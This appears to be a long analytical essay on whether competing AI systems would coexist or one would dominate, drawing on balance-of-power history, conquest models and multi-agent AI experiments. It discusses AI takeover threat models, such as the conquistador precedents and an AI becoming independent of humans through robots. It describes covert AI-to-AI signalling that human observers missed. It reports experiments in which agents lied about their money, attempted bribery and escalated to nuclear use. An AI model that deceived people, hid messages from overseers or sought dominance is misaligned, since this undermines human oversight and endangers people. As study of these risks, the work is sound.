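Many scholars of international relations have believed that when one state threatens to dominate, the others restore the balance by allying against it, building up their own forces or copying its methods, so no state ends up controlling the rest. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But the theory and most of the evidence for it came from modern Europe, so nobody knew whether Europe was typical.

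*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other systems. In the book, a group of states is a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. A balance is a system with two or more leading powers. A system is hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. *Hegemony* means that one state effectively controls another's foreign policy, so a state can have hegemony over much of a system but not all of it.

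| System | Period | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | Mauryan Empire |
| China | Until 221 BCE | Qin |
| Mediterranean (two studies) | Mainly around 200 BCE | Rome |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | Aztecs, among others |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China |

These cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". Assyria's neighbours failed to contain it, the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great failed to contain Rome, and the other Chinese states failed to contain Qin. Greece in the fifth century BC is a less clear case, because the sea between Greece and Asia seriously hindered Persian expansion.

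Eight studies are enough to disprove a universal law, since that takes only one clear exception. But they don't show how often balances fail, because a collection with so many famous empires could easily make failure look more common than it was. Kaufman and colleagues also tested their claims against a database covering most of known international history. Multipolar systems have frequently given way to a single dominant power, but many may also have lasted.

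The political scientist Daniel Nexon reached a similar verdict in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject. He argued that a "weak" version of the theory might be worth saving. In his own summary, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he explains that such a version separates what states do from what happens to the system, so states may try to balance against the strongest and still not end up with a balance.

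### Hegemony is less than total control

Rome is the standard example of an empire that dominated a whole system, yet it never controlled the Picts in Scotland, the larger German tribes or the Parthian Empire. Kaufman and colleagues count Rome's system as hierarchical because Rome dominated most of it. But Rome was not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it could not stop some of its neighbours from threatening it.

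Political scientists usually call a system "unipolar" if one state is much stronger than all the others, even if it can't control them. Many of them called the world unipolar after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In the sense used here, it was still multipolar, because the United States could not control China or Russia.

One common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the great powers' shares of military capability, the same sum used in the yard-sale model proof. By one estimate it was 0.267 in 2023, slightly above the 0.25 that four equal powers would give. Yet scholars still disagree about whether the world has one leading power, two or several.

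History is good evidence that rough equality among states often breaks down, but much weaker evidence that one state ends up with everything, because no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Dominant human powers have also lost their dominance. Researchers tracked the size of the largest state or empire in several regions and found 22 jumps that made it at least a third larger than its three previous peaks, but also 19 large falls. An empire that has beaten all its current rivals can still break up or face a new rival, whereas a singleton, by definition, can prevent both.

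### Why the others did not stop the leader

Weaker states have often failed to unite because each hoped the others would do the fighting, and weaker AIs might fail for the same reason. But even states willing to fight could pick the wrong enemy. If a new power is rising while an old one is still dominant, an alliance that brings down the old one may clear the way for the new one. A state may also side with a strong but distant power against a slightly weaker neighbour that seems more dangerous. If that neighbour was the distant power's main rival, defeating it removes the biggest obstacle to the distant power's hegemony.

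An ambitious state can make such mistakes more likely. It has the most reason to divide the states that most need to cooperate against it. It can offer one enemy a separate peace while it attacks another, or bribe officials and support factions inside the states it wants to conquer. Victoria Tin-bor Hui emphasises these tactics in her study of ancient China.

Copying the leading state should help its rivals keep up, but it can be hard even when everyone can see how that state became strong. A reform that lets a king raise more taxes or soldiers usually takes money or influence from people inside his state, and they will resist it. Rivals may therefore keep falling behind.

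Whether a balance of power lasts also depends on how much strength a conqueror gains from each conquest. Suppose a state with 40 units of power conquers one with 20. If it can govern the new territory well enough to use half of its resources, it will have 50 units for the next war and be closer to hegemony. If the territory yields 5 units but takes 15 to hold down, the state will have only 30 and has reason to stop conquering. In the repeated contests described earlier, every win makes the winner stronger, but a real conquest does so only when the conqueror can govern what it takes.

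Kaufman and colleagues expect large empires to become more likely when rulers find better ways to govern and to move people and messages over long distances. A balance that held for centuries could fail quickly after such an improvement. Local loyalties make large empires less likely, because people attached to their own state or culture are more likely to rebel against a conqueror, and an empire that keeps having to put down revolts has less to spend on its next war.

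### Why did China unite while Europe stayed divided?

For more than two centuries, none of China's seven major states could dominate the rest. Then Qin conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BCE. China broke apart again several times, sometimes for long periods, but later rulers kept reuniting it. In Europe, no state since Rome has ruled all the western lands that Rome did.

The best-known explanation is the *fractured-land hypothesis*, which the geographer Jared Diamond popularised in 1997. He argued that mountains, forests, large islands and an indented coastline kept Europe divided. China had a smoother coast and no large island nearby that threatened it. Its agricultural heartland also lay along two long rivers that people could easily travel between and later linked with canals.

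An obvious problem with this is that China is more mountainous than Europe. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, report that more than 37 per cent of modern China is mountainous, compared with little more than 10 per cent of Europe. Even without Tibet and the other regions beyond China's traditional farmland, more than 33 per cent of China is above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

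They reply that where the mountains are matters more than how many there are. Europe's ranges separate Italy and Spain from France and make Switzerland and Austria hard to conquer. The mountains and the sea divide Europe into several productive regions of similar size, each able to support a strong state. China's highest land is in the south and west, so the great northern plain is undivided.

The way farmland is divided matters because once one state holds most of it, the others can't stop that state even by uniting. Weaker AIs would face the same problem. Suppose one plain holds 60 per cent of a region's farmland and four valleys hold 10 per cent each. Whoever unites the plain outweighs all four valleys together. If the farmland is instead split equally among five valleys, a state that unites one of them still faces the other 80 per cent.

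### Running history many times

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a computer model. They divided the world into small hexagonal cells, each with data on its terrain, climate and farmland. States in the model grow by fighting their neighbours, and chance affects both when wars break out and who wins them. The researchers ran the model many times to see whether Europe usually stayed divided while China united.

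In the simulations, China usually united sooner than Europe. Terrain alone was enough to produce this difference, even when land quality was the same everywhere. The location of the best farmland could also produce it without mountains. The difference disappeared only when the researchers removed both effects. Europe's simulated states also tended to be medium-sized, as the real ones were, rather than tiny, fragile and numerous like those in Southeast Asia.

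These results show that geography could have produced the difference, but not that it did. The model leaves out several other explanations. Peter Turchin, who pioneered this kind of simulation, thinks China's early unity is what needs explaining. He and his colleagues argue that constant war with steppe nomads favoured large, cohesive states. The first Qin emperor standardised Chinese writing, which may have made later reunification easier. Hui rejects the idea that either outcome was destined, and thinks Europe could easily have ended up united.

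The model also does worse in Africa and the Americas, where states grew more slowly than it predicts. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that disease in Africa and the slow spread of maize in the Americas may explain why. Those are reasonable guesses, but they mean that a model with only terrain and farmland works best in the two places the hypothesis was meant to explain.

Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in the cases they studied. The city-states of Sumer, on the flat land of Mesopotamia, were arguably as hard to absorb into an empire as those of mountainous Greece, yet the Medes united Iran, which is also mountainous. The Aegean Sea hindered Persia's expansion, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean for transport.

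I think these findings conflict less than they seem to. The number of mountains predicts little, because mountains help preserve a balance only when they separate regions that are each strong enough to resist the others. Even then, the protection depends on technology, since a sea is a barrier only to a state that can't supply an army across it. Geography plausibly explains Europe's long division, but it gives us no reason to think that a similar balance would survive a large change in transport or weapons.

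### Balances that outsiders saved or ended

Outside powers also helped preserve Europe's balance. The twentieth-century historian Ludwig Dehio argued that new powers at the edges of the European system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered it in time to stop a state in the centre from dominating. Russia was crucial in defeating Napoleon, and both countries were crucial in defeating Hitler. Without this help, the other European states might have failed to contain either man.

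Kaufman and colleagues describe how an expanding empire may even create such opponents. As it takes over the states on its border, it comes into contact with tribes it could once ignore. Those tribes are now under pressure to organise themselves as the empire does, and some become states strong enough to stop it. This can restore the balance only while there are still people outside the system to draw in, and a system that already covers the whole Earth has no outside powers like Russia or America at its edge.

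Outsiders have ended balances of power too. Rome, and later its eastern half, faced Sasanian Persia for about four centuries, from 224 to 628, and neither destroyed the other. Within a few decades, Arab armies had conquered Persia and taken Egypt and Syria from Rome. The Mongols conquered both the Jin and the Song, which had divided China between them for about a century.

Other balances have been much shorter. The rivalry between the Chinese states of Chu and Jin lasted about 90 years, from 636 to 546 BCE. The Cold War lasted from 1947 to 1991 and ended because the Soviet Union collapsed from within, although its nuclear weapons still protected it from conquest. The examples range from a few decades to four centuries, so there is no typical lifetime to apply to AIs, and the dates depend partly on when historians say a balance began and ended.

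### Which societies does conflict favour?

A balance can also fail because rivals differ in how well they turn resources into strength. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, Levine and Modica (2012) built a mathematical model of what survives when societies spread mainly by conquest. They conclude that conflict favours the strongest of the societies that want to expand and whose people have no reason to change what they are doing.

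In the model, the world consists of identical plots of land. The people on each plot choose how to produce, consume, have children and organise their politics, and care only about what happens on their own plot. If everyone is doing what is best for them given what the others do, which economists call a *Nash equilibrium*, the arrangement stays in place until an outside force disrupts it. Otherwise, people may try something else, so even a very strong society doesn't last if its members would be better off breaking its rules.

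Plots affect one another only through conflict. In each period, one plot may lose its existing arrangement, either because a conqueror imposes a new one or because the plot falls into disorder. Stronger societies are less likely to have their arrangements overturned and more likely to overturn those of others. A tiny invader has almost no chance against an established society, but it has a substantial chance once it has grown to a comparable size.

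Some of these events are so unlikely that it takes a long time for the winner to become clear. Levine and Modica describe how unlikely each event is by how quickly its probability shrinks as a small number, ε, approaches zero. Suppose a weak society has a chance ε of collapsing in each period and a strong one has a chance ε³. If ε is 0.01, the weak society lasts about 100 periods on average and the strong one about a million. If each replaces the other when it collapses, the strong one will be in place 99.99 per cent of the time, although it too will eventually fall.

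In the model, a society's strength comes from its *free resources*, which are what it has left for attack and defence after feeding its people, giving them a reason to work, and providing everything else, including luxuries for its elite. In the simplest version, each person needs a fixed amount to survive and the rest of the output is free. The table shows a made-up society whose output is 20 times the square root of its population and whose members each need one unit to survive.

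| Population | Output | Output per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 0 |

The society of 400 has the most people and produces the most, but everybody is on the edge of starvation, so nobody can leave the fields to fight. The society of one is rich but has little to fight with, so conflict favours the society of 100. Here Levine and Modica disagree with the usual reading of the economist Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until most people can barely survive.

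The winners need not be efficient either. In another example, bureaucrats turn goods people would like to consume into free resources. The strongest society employs no bureaucrats if they are very bad at this, and only a few if they are very good at it. If they are somewhere in between, it employs many and wastes a lot of output. A society can therefore win because it is good at collecting resources for war, even though its people would be better off with different institutions.

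The condition about expansion matters because an expansionist society is better at taking back land it has lost. A peaceful society may be just as strong, but if it never retakes anything, each successful invasion makes it smaller. The model doesn't require the winning society to enjoy imposing its way of life on its neighbours. Aggressive invaders with weak institutions of their own, such as the empire of Alexander the Great, may do much of the breaking up of established societies.

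This suggests that an AI content to defend its share could slowly lose it to others that always want more. But the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Levine and Modica consider the strongest to be that a single number can measure a society's strength. They also assume that all plots of land are identical, so no mountains or seas can protect a weaker society. Such barriers may be why Europe remained divided.

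The model also explains the spread of institutions better than it explains who ends up controlling them. European states copied one another's armies and tax systems for centuries without coming under a single government. Conflict could therefore make the survivors alike without reducing them to one.

### States that disappeared from lasting balances

A balance of power can survive the destruction of one of its members. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three steps, and it did not exist as an independent state again until 1918. The great powers still held one another in check. Poland's neighbours divided it three ways partly to preserve the balance among themselves, by preventing any one of them from gaining too much.

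The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that jealousy among the great powers had protected small states that could not protect themselves. That can happen if each great power would rather keep a small state independent than let a rival have it. But if the great powers can agree on how to divide it, the same jealousy gives each a reason to insist on a share. A weak AI between two strong ones could likewise be protected or divided, and might not know which until the strong ones had finished negotiating.

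Small states have sometimes survived without a balance of power. Under the Ming dynasty, China dominated East Asia, and Korea and Vietnam recognised its superior rank but kept their own governments. David Kang's study of the region in *The Balance of Power in World History* attributes the stability of this arrangement to China's power, trade, ideas about China's place in the world, and an accepted order of rank. However, China ruled Vietnam directly for about 20 years in the early fifteenth century, so recognising China's rank did not guarantee a state's survival.

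### Is conquest becoming rarer?

Since 1945, states have rarely conquered and absorbed a whole country that other states recognised as independent. One explanation is the spread of the norm that nations should govern themselves, which some scholars think also did much to end the European colonial empires. Some researchers offer another explanation, that a modern conqueror spends more on holding territory than it gets from it, but others think conquest can still be profitable.

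Nuclear weapons and American power are also plausible explanations, and the explanations are hard to separate because they all apply to the same period. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. A norm against conquest played a part, but so did an army much stronger than Iraq's. If small states are safe mainly because one very strong state protects them, their survival is better evidence about what happens under a dominant power than about what happens in a balance of power.

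Conquest has not disappeared either. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. And after only eighty years, we can't yet tell whether the restraint on conquest since 1945 is a permanent change or ordinary luck. If it had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would still have had a 45 per cent chance of lasting until now.

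## Where does the comparison with human societies fail?

Even if every balance of power among humans had lasted, this would be evidence about AIs only if AIs resembled humans in whatever ways made those balances last. People who draw the comparison rarely spell this step out. In full, their argument is:

1. Humans have conflicting goals.
2. No human has ever taken over the world.
3. AIs would be like humans in the respects that explain why not.
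4. So AIs with conflicting goals would probably coexist too.

The first two premises are true. The third depends on why no human has taken over the world, and a lack of ambition isn't the reason.

Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* gives a hopeful version of the argument. Civilisation already gets people and institutions with different goals to cooperate, because each is constrained by all the others, and AIs could join on the same terms. But this works only while every agent is small compared with the rest. An agent that grows to nearly the size of the rest of the world may no longer have a reason to keep to the rules. The comparison therefore depends on whether the things that have kept humans small would also keep AIs small.

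### One body and one lifetime

Adults differ fairly little in ability. A dozen ordinary people could stop even the cleverest or strongest person if they saw what he was doing. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered people roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. The strongest person also has to sleep, and has to trust someone to guard him while he does.

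AIs don't sleep, and they could be far more unequal than humans are, since one might run on a thousand times as many chips as another. Beren Millidge notes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that a high IQ helps humans only somewhat in gaining power. He thinks AIs might be better at turning intelligence into power, because their abilities are more even across fields. This difference favours a single winner only if one AI gets far ahead of the others. The comparison with humans works much better for AIs as closely matched as the leading models were in mid-2026.

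Human rulers die. When Alexander the Great died in 323 BCE, his generals fought over his empire and divided it. An AI may have no natural lifespan, so a small advantage could build up for much longer. If one side's resources grow by 5 per cent a year relative to its rival's, the ratio between them rises about fourfold in a 30-year reign and about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

Death helps explain why no person has taken over the world, but it is a much weaker explanation of why no state has, because states outlive their rulers. AIs may also have a succession problem. An AI that has to build a more capable successor every few months to keep up with its rivals risks handing its power to something with different goals, and it takes that risk far more often than a dynasty does.

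### Needing other people

Rulers need soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The Russian monarchy fell within days in 1917 after soldiers in the capital joined the protesters instead of shooting them. This dependence weakens even rulers who stay in power. An emperor who fears that a successful general will march on the capital has a reason to keep his best generals away from his best troops.

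Rulers also depend on what other people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, quickly out of date and hard to put into words. Even with all that knowledge, one person couldn't process it, since one low estimate puts conscious human reasoning at about 60 bits per second. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI loosens both limits, because it can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy and it increases how much data the headquarters can process.

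They model a company with *N* identical local managers, whose headquarters can process information about only *K* of their sites. Let λ be the number by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the fraction of that effort's value, before the multiplication, that the manager could get without headquarters. If headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge, central ownership is sure to produce more when

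λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With ten managers and α at 0.2, λ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can process only two sites, but only 1.24 if it can process all ten. Some companies moved toward centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

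The model is about which arrangement produces the most, not who can seize power, but an AI that didn't need anybody else's local knowledge would have one less reason to share control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some limits would remain. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make many decisions by itself. No contract can cover every possible event, and AIs trained on past data can fail in rare situations. These are good reasons to leave decisions to local agents, but those agents could be copies of the AI at the centre rather than rivals.

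For now, AIs depend on people as much as any king did. People make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, and an AI that lost their help couldn't keep running for long. But this limit on their power will weaken as robots take over the work, and the leading AI may be the first to have enough robots to do without people.

### Copies and growth

Human rulers have to appoint deputies, who have ambitions of their own. An AI could instead fill every post with a copy of itself. Its rivals could do the same, so copying doesn't favour any particular AI, but it removes an obstacle that human rulers face.

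The copies might not stay loyal, though. They would learn different things in different jobs, and their goals could diverge. A rival might also capture a copy, alter it and send it back, or find a message that makes one copy misbehave and send that message to all of them. The AI could reduce these risks by having its copies check one another, but it would then spend resources policing itself, as states do.

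Copies that all act alike also can't spread their risk. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) shows this in a model where AIs of one lineage either stay aligned with humans, which is a disadvantage in normal times but helps in a crisis, or act for themselves. Suppose bold copies double in a normal period but fall to a tenth in a crisis, cautious copies always grow by 10 per cent, and one period in five is a crisis. If all the copies are bold, or all are cautious, they grow by about 10 per cent per period in the long run. If the AI makes half of them bold and half cautious at the start of each period, they grow by about 28 per cent. A sensible AI could therefore avoid much of the harm of acting alike by giving its copies different instructions.

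People also multiply slowly. Even a population growing by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, so the neighbours of a rising state have usually had years to form alliances or copy its methods. An AI could add workers as fast as it could get the chips and power to run them. That would take time, but it could still be much faster than raising children.

The comparison with human societies fails if the leader's growth speeds up more than its rivals' ability to respond. Faster growth alone isn't enough. If AIs did everything a hundred times as fast as humans, including making alliances and building defences, a century of rivalry would fit into a year and might end as it would among humans.

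### Why large organisations slow down

Large empires had plenty of people and outlived their founders, yet they all stopped growing, partly because it is hard to get many people to act together. If 50 offices all deal directly with one another, they need 1,225 links. Going through a separate central office reduces that to 50, but the centre may be unable to cope, so large organisations add layers of managers. Information gets lost at each layer. If every layer passes on 90 per cent of what matters, only 59 per cent is left after five layers.

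The people inside an organisation also have goals of their own. As it grows, its survival depends less on what any one member does, and a member's career depends more on beating colleagues than on beating outsiders. Officials may therefore hide bad news, build up their own departments or take bribes, and the organisation has to spend more on watching them.

Robin Hanson, in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, notes that ancient empires sometimes covered wide areas but left most activities alone as long as people paid tribute. Better ways of organising later allowed larger firms and governments. So the limit on how much one centre can control has risen before, even though human brains stayed the same.

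Millidge argues that AIs might be "mostly free" of the coordination problems that slow large human organisations. The parts of one AI would share a goal, so they would have no careers to advance at each other's expense. They could also send one another their internal states, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, at terabytes per second. Humans communicate at something like one word per second, and words are ambiguous. An AI as large as a big corporation might then keep growing well past the size at which a human organisation slows down.

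The most important difference between AIs and humans may be that an AI could be as powerful as a state and as unified in its goals as a person. There is nothing like that in the historical record, since a person has fairly unified goals but little power, and a state has a lot of power but is full of people who disagree.

An empire that collapsed because its governors rebelled is poor evidence that an AI would collapse too, which limits how much of the historical record we can use. By Millidge's rough dating, internal problems were the main obstacle to world conquest until about the seventeenth or eighteenth century, when coalitions of rival states became the main obstacle. If so, only the last three or four centuries provide much evidence about rival coalitions, a check that would also apply to AIs. The date is debatable, since Chinese and Greek states formed alliances against strong neighbours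 more than two thousand years ago.

### Do copies of today's AIs work well together?

Current systems don't coordinate nearly as easily as this argument suggests. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent in a team one piece of a problem, such as part of a list to sort, and let the agents send messages or share files. All the agents ran the same model. The study compared the teams' success rate with that of a single agent that had all the data.

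With one of the three models, teams of two had success rates 15 to 49 per cent lower than a single agent's. For teams of 50, the rates were 80 to 100 per cent lower on the two harder kinds of task. The other models showed similar trends. The agents often collected most of the information they needed but failed to combine it into a correct answer, so sharing a model and a goal was not enough to make them act as a single agent.

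Teams of AI agents do better when the work can be split into separate parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. Team performance ranged from 81 per cent better than a single agent, on financial analysis that the team could split up, to 70 per cent worse, on planning where each step depended on the one before. Agents that worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a central agent checked their work.

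Part of the problem is that an agent has to fit its reasoning into a short message, which loses information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that these losses compound from layer to layer, much as they do in a human hierarchy. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents makes each one more efficient at first, but that coordination overhead later brings diminishing returns. A more structured team can reduce some of that overhead.

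These experiments are good evidence that identical copies don't automatically coordinate well, but much weaker evidence about the AIs Millidge has in mind. Liu and colleagues used open-weight models from 2025, and newer models may be much better at combining information across copies. The agents also communicated in text instead of sending one another their internal states.

If AIs learn to share internal states, the strongest AI may benefit more than a coalition opposing it would. Copies of one model can probably read each other's states easily, but rivals with different designs would have to translate theirs and might not want to reveal them. The strongest AI's copies would then coordinate easily, while its opponents would still have to negotiate much as humans do.

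### When unequal human groups met

Most rivals in human history had fairly similar weapons and ways of organising themselves. The European conquests in the Americas are the best-known exception. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) offers them as possible precedents for an AI takeover, though he warns that he is not a historian and that they prove nothing about AI.

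By Kokotajlo's figures, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, 16 cannons and 13 boats for the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. He also had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of his force. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. According to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, the siege took three months.

Many of the Spaniards' allies against the Aztecs came from Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. Other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, tried to stay neutral or changed sides during the war. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Many local states had in effect joined a coalition to balance the power of the Aztecs, when the Spaniards were the greater threat.

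Smallpox killed many people on all sides, including an Aztec emperor in 1520, but it spared most of the Spaniards, probably because they had already had it as children. It weakened the Aztecs during the war and left the Spaniards' surviving allies less able to resist them afterwards. Francisco Pizarro, who according to Kokotajlo arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, was also lucky, because the Incas were just coming out of a civil war.

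These cases show that a newcomer doesn't need more power than everyone else combined if it can join an existing conflict. An AI might likewise offer to help weaker AIs, or human governments, against whichever rival they feared most. But Spain had better weapons, allies and the disease all helping it at once, so we can't tell how far it would have got with the weapons alone. An AI might not have a plague to help it unless it created one.

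A gap in capability doesn't always let one side take everything either. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted the Spaniards' horses and kept much of their land independent until the 1880s. Cortés didn't end up ruling an empire, because he depended on the Spanish crown and it cut back his power. An AI acting for itself might not have a government it depends on.

### Differences that could help AIs coexist

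Humans can't read each other's minds, whereas AIs may be able to inspect each other's code and check that a promise is sincere, which would make peace easier. But AIs could also be better at deceiving each other. The Foresight Institute notes that humans are bad at hiding their emotions and that most feel ashamed when they break a rule. It describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had secret bad news about Microsoft and was allowed to talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint, but human observers didn't.

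AIs may also plan much further ahead than human rulers, which could make them either more or less willing to go to war. Suppose a war would cost the winner five years' income but permanently raise its income by 20 per cent. The war would take 25 years to pay for itself, so it would benefit an AI planning for centuries but not a ruler with 15 years to live. But the AI would also expect centuries of benefit from trade and a good reputation, so it would lose more if the war destroyed them.

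Finally, AIs might be better than humans at predicting who would win a war, and so fight fewer wars that start because both sides are overconfident. This would do more to keep the peace than to preserve a balance of power. If both sides know that the stronger one has a 99 per cent chance of winning with few losses, it can demand nearly everything, and the weaker one's best option is to agree. Human conquerors have often had to worry that they had misjudged their chances, and that doubt has probably protected some of their neighbours.

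### What is left of the argument

The comparison with humans does refute one simple argument for a single winner, that agents with opposing goals must fight until only one is left. Humans have always had opposing goals, and many still coexist. If rival AIs have similar abilities, depend on others for what they need and have time to respond to each other's gains, they may well coexist for the same reasons.

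The comparison with human societies gives us little reason to expect a balance of power to survive a large gap in capability. No human has ever been a thousand times as capable as another, or able to run a state alone. When human groups with very different capabilities met, the weaker side often lost its independence, even if it had far more people.

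## What happens when today's AI agents compete with one another?

Human history is only a rough guide to rival AIs, so it helps to look at how existing AIs behave when they compete. Researchers have put AI agents into simulated towns, wars and markets where one agent's gain can be another's loss. They can then see whether any agents fail, whether the survivors end up unequal, whether agents ally or collude, and whether the result changes with the model or the rules.

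Two experiments from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. In *Artificial Leviathan*, agents competing for scarce resources came to accept a common ruler. GovSim tested whether agents could share a resource without using it up. Both used models that are now several generations old, and newer models have behaved so differently from one another that neither result reliably predicts what they will do.

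### Ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to delete it. Agents could talk, trade, steal, punch each other and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade theft, violence and arson. They could also vote on proposals, such as a new rule or a punishment, which took effect in the town if at least 70 per cent of the votes were in favour. Nobody gave the agents opposing goals, so any rivalry came from scarcity.

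The researchers set up five such towns. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model in each town. In the fifth, the agents used a mixture of the four models. The last column shows how unequally the survivors shared the town's currency, from 0 if they all had the same amount to 1 if one agent had everything.

| Model | Survivors | Crime | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
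|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Kept rising | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson from early on | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | – |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 0.59 |

Nobody won in the two towns that died out. The Grok agents were all dead within four days, which looks more like mutual ruin than conquest. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly fought, but they didn't coordinate either. They never cast a vote, so they must all have run out of energy. A rival faces this danger when its income falls below Hirshleifer's viability minimum, the amount it needs to survive.

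The mixed town came closest to concentrated power. Its Gini coefficient was 0.59, compared with 0.48 in Claude's town. On the usual formula, three agents can't score above 0.67, so 0.59 would mean that the richest survivor had about 90 per cent of the money. Some researchers correct the formula for small groups. If the 0.59 includes that correction, the richest survivor had between 59 and 73 per cent. Akkil and colleagues warn that the measure is unreliable for groups this small.

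Being rich didn't give that agent control of the town hall, though. Two votes out of three are only 67 per cent, which wasn't enough to pass a proposal, so when all three survivors voted, any one of them could block it. The survivors also tried to enlarge their group, and spent days preparing to welcome a fourth agent, which never appeared. Two Claude agents wrote it an open letter saying that four members would cope with faults better than three. This matches a well-known result in computer science, that it takes at least four computers to guarantee agreement when one of them lies.

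However, the town hall works because the software carries out whatever passes, and no agent can resist the software. The agents therefore live under something like a state, so even the peace in Claude's town is only weak evidence about how AIs would behave with no authority above them.

### Company changes behaviour

Agents in the mixed town sometimes behaved differently from agents using the same model elsewhere. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they were among themselves, but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think the more law-abiding agents around them may have restrained them. If so, whether AIs coexist may depend on which other AIs are present. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and they may have had different opportunities to break the rules.

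Agents using the same model also behaved differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, while the third committed three.

The agents were bad at making deals. In Grok's town, they made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the records show only two confirmed vote trades, and in one of them the seller publicly rejected the deal and returned the money. None of the bribes went through because of small commitment problems: the payment never arrived, the other agent voted the other way, or somebody gave the money back.

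Claude's town had no crime but the most confirmed lies. Eighteen times, an agent asked the others for money and said it had none, although the records showed that it did. An agent that follows the rules may therefore still be hard to trust in a negotiation.

Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and got the same broad outcome, but their figures come from one run of each. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and warn against using the results to rank developers.

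### Nuclear crises between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models lead two rival nuclear powers with directly opposing aims. Each turn, both sides announce what they intend to do and then choose an action, which doesn't have to match the announcement. Their 30 options range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. An action has a small chance of being replaced by a more aggressive one, and the other side doesn't know that this was an accident.

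Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. In 18 of them, two different models played each other, and in the other three a model played a copy of itself. The table shows wins and losses against other models.

| | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The rules guaranteed that every game had a winner. Most games ended in a knockout (86 per cent according to the text, but 19 out of 21 according to a table), and the side that was ahead at the end won the rest. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and alerts, although one side slowly lost territory. Under rules that didn't require a winner, this game might have counted as coexistence.

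GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines and none of its games without them. It mostly held back when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. A deadline made it much more aggressive. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six wins coming in those eight games would have been only about 3 per cent. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the whole explanation.

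Resources mattered less than the contest models would suggest. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57 per cent of the nuclear strength but lost every game against other AIs. This doesn't refute the contest models, because they describe what happens when rivals actually use their resources to fight. But it means an AI's strength isn't enough to predict whether it will survive.

Two copies of Claude with opposing roles fought each other even though they were the same model. They were making nuclear moves by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. This fits the earlier point that copies are rivals if they want different things.

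### Would the models accept less than victory?

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a small concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the original line, which happened 45 times. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear moves.

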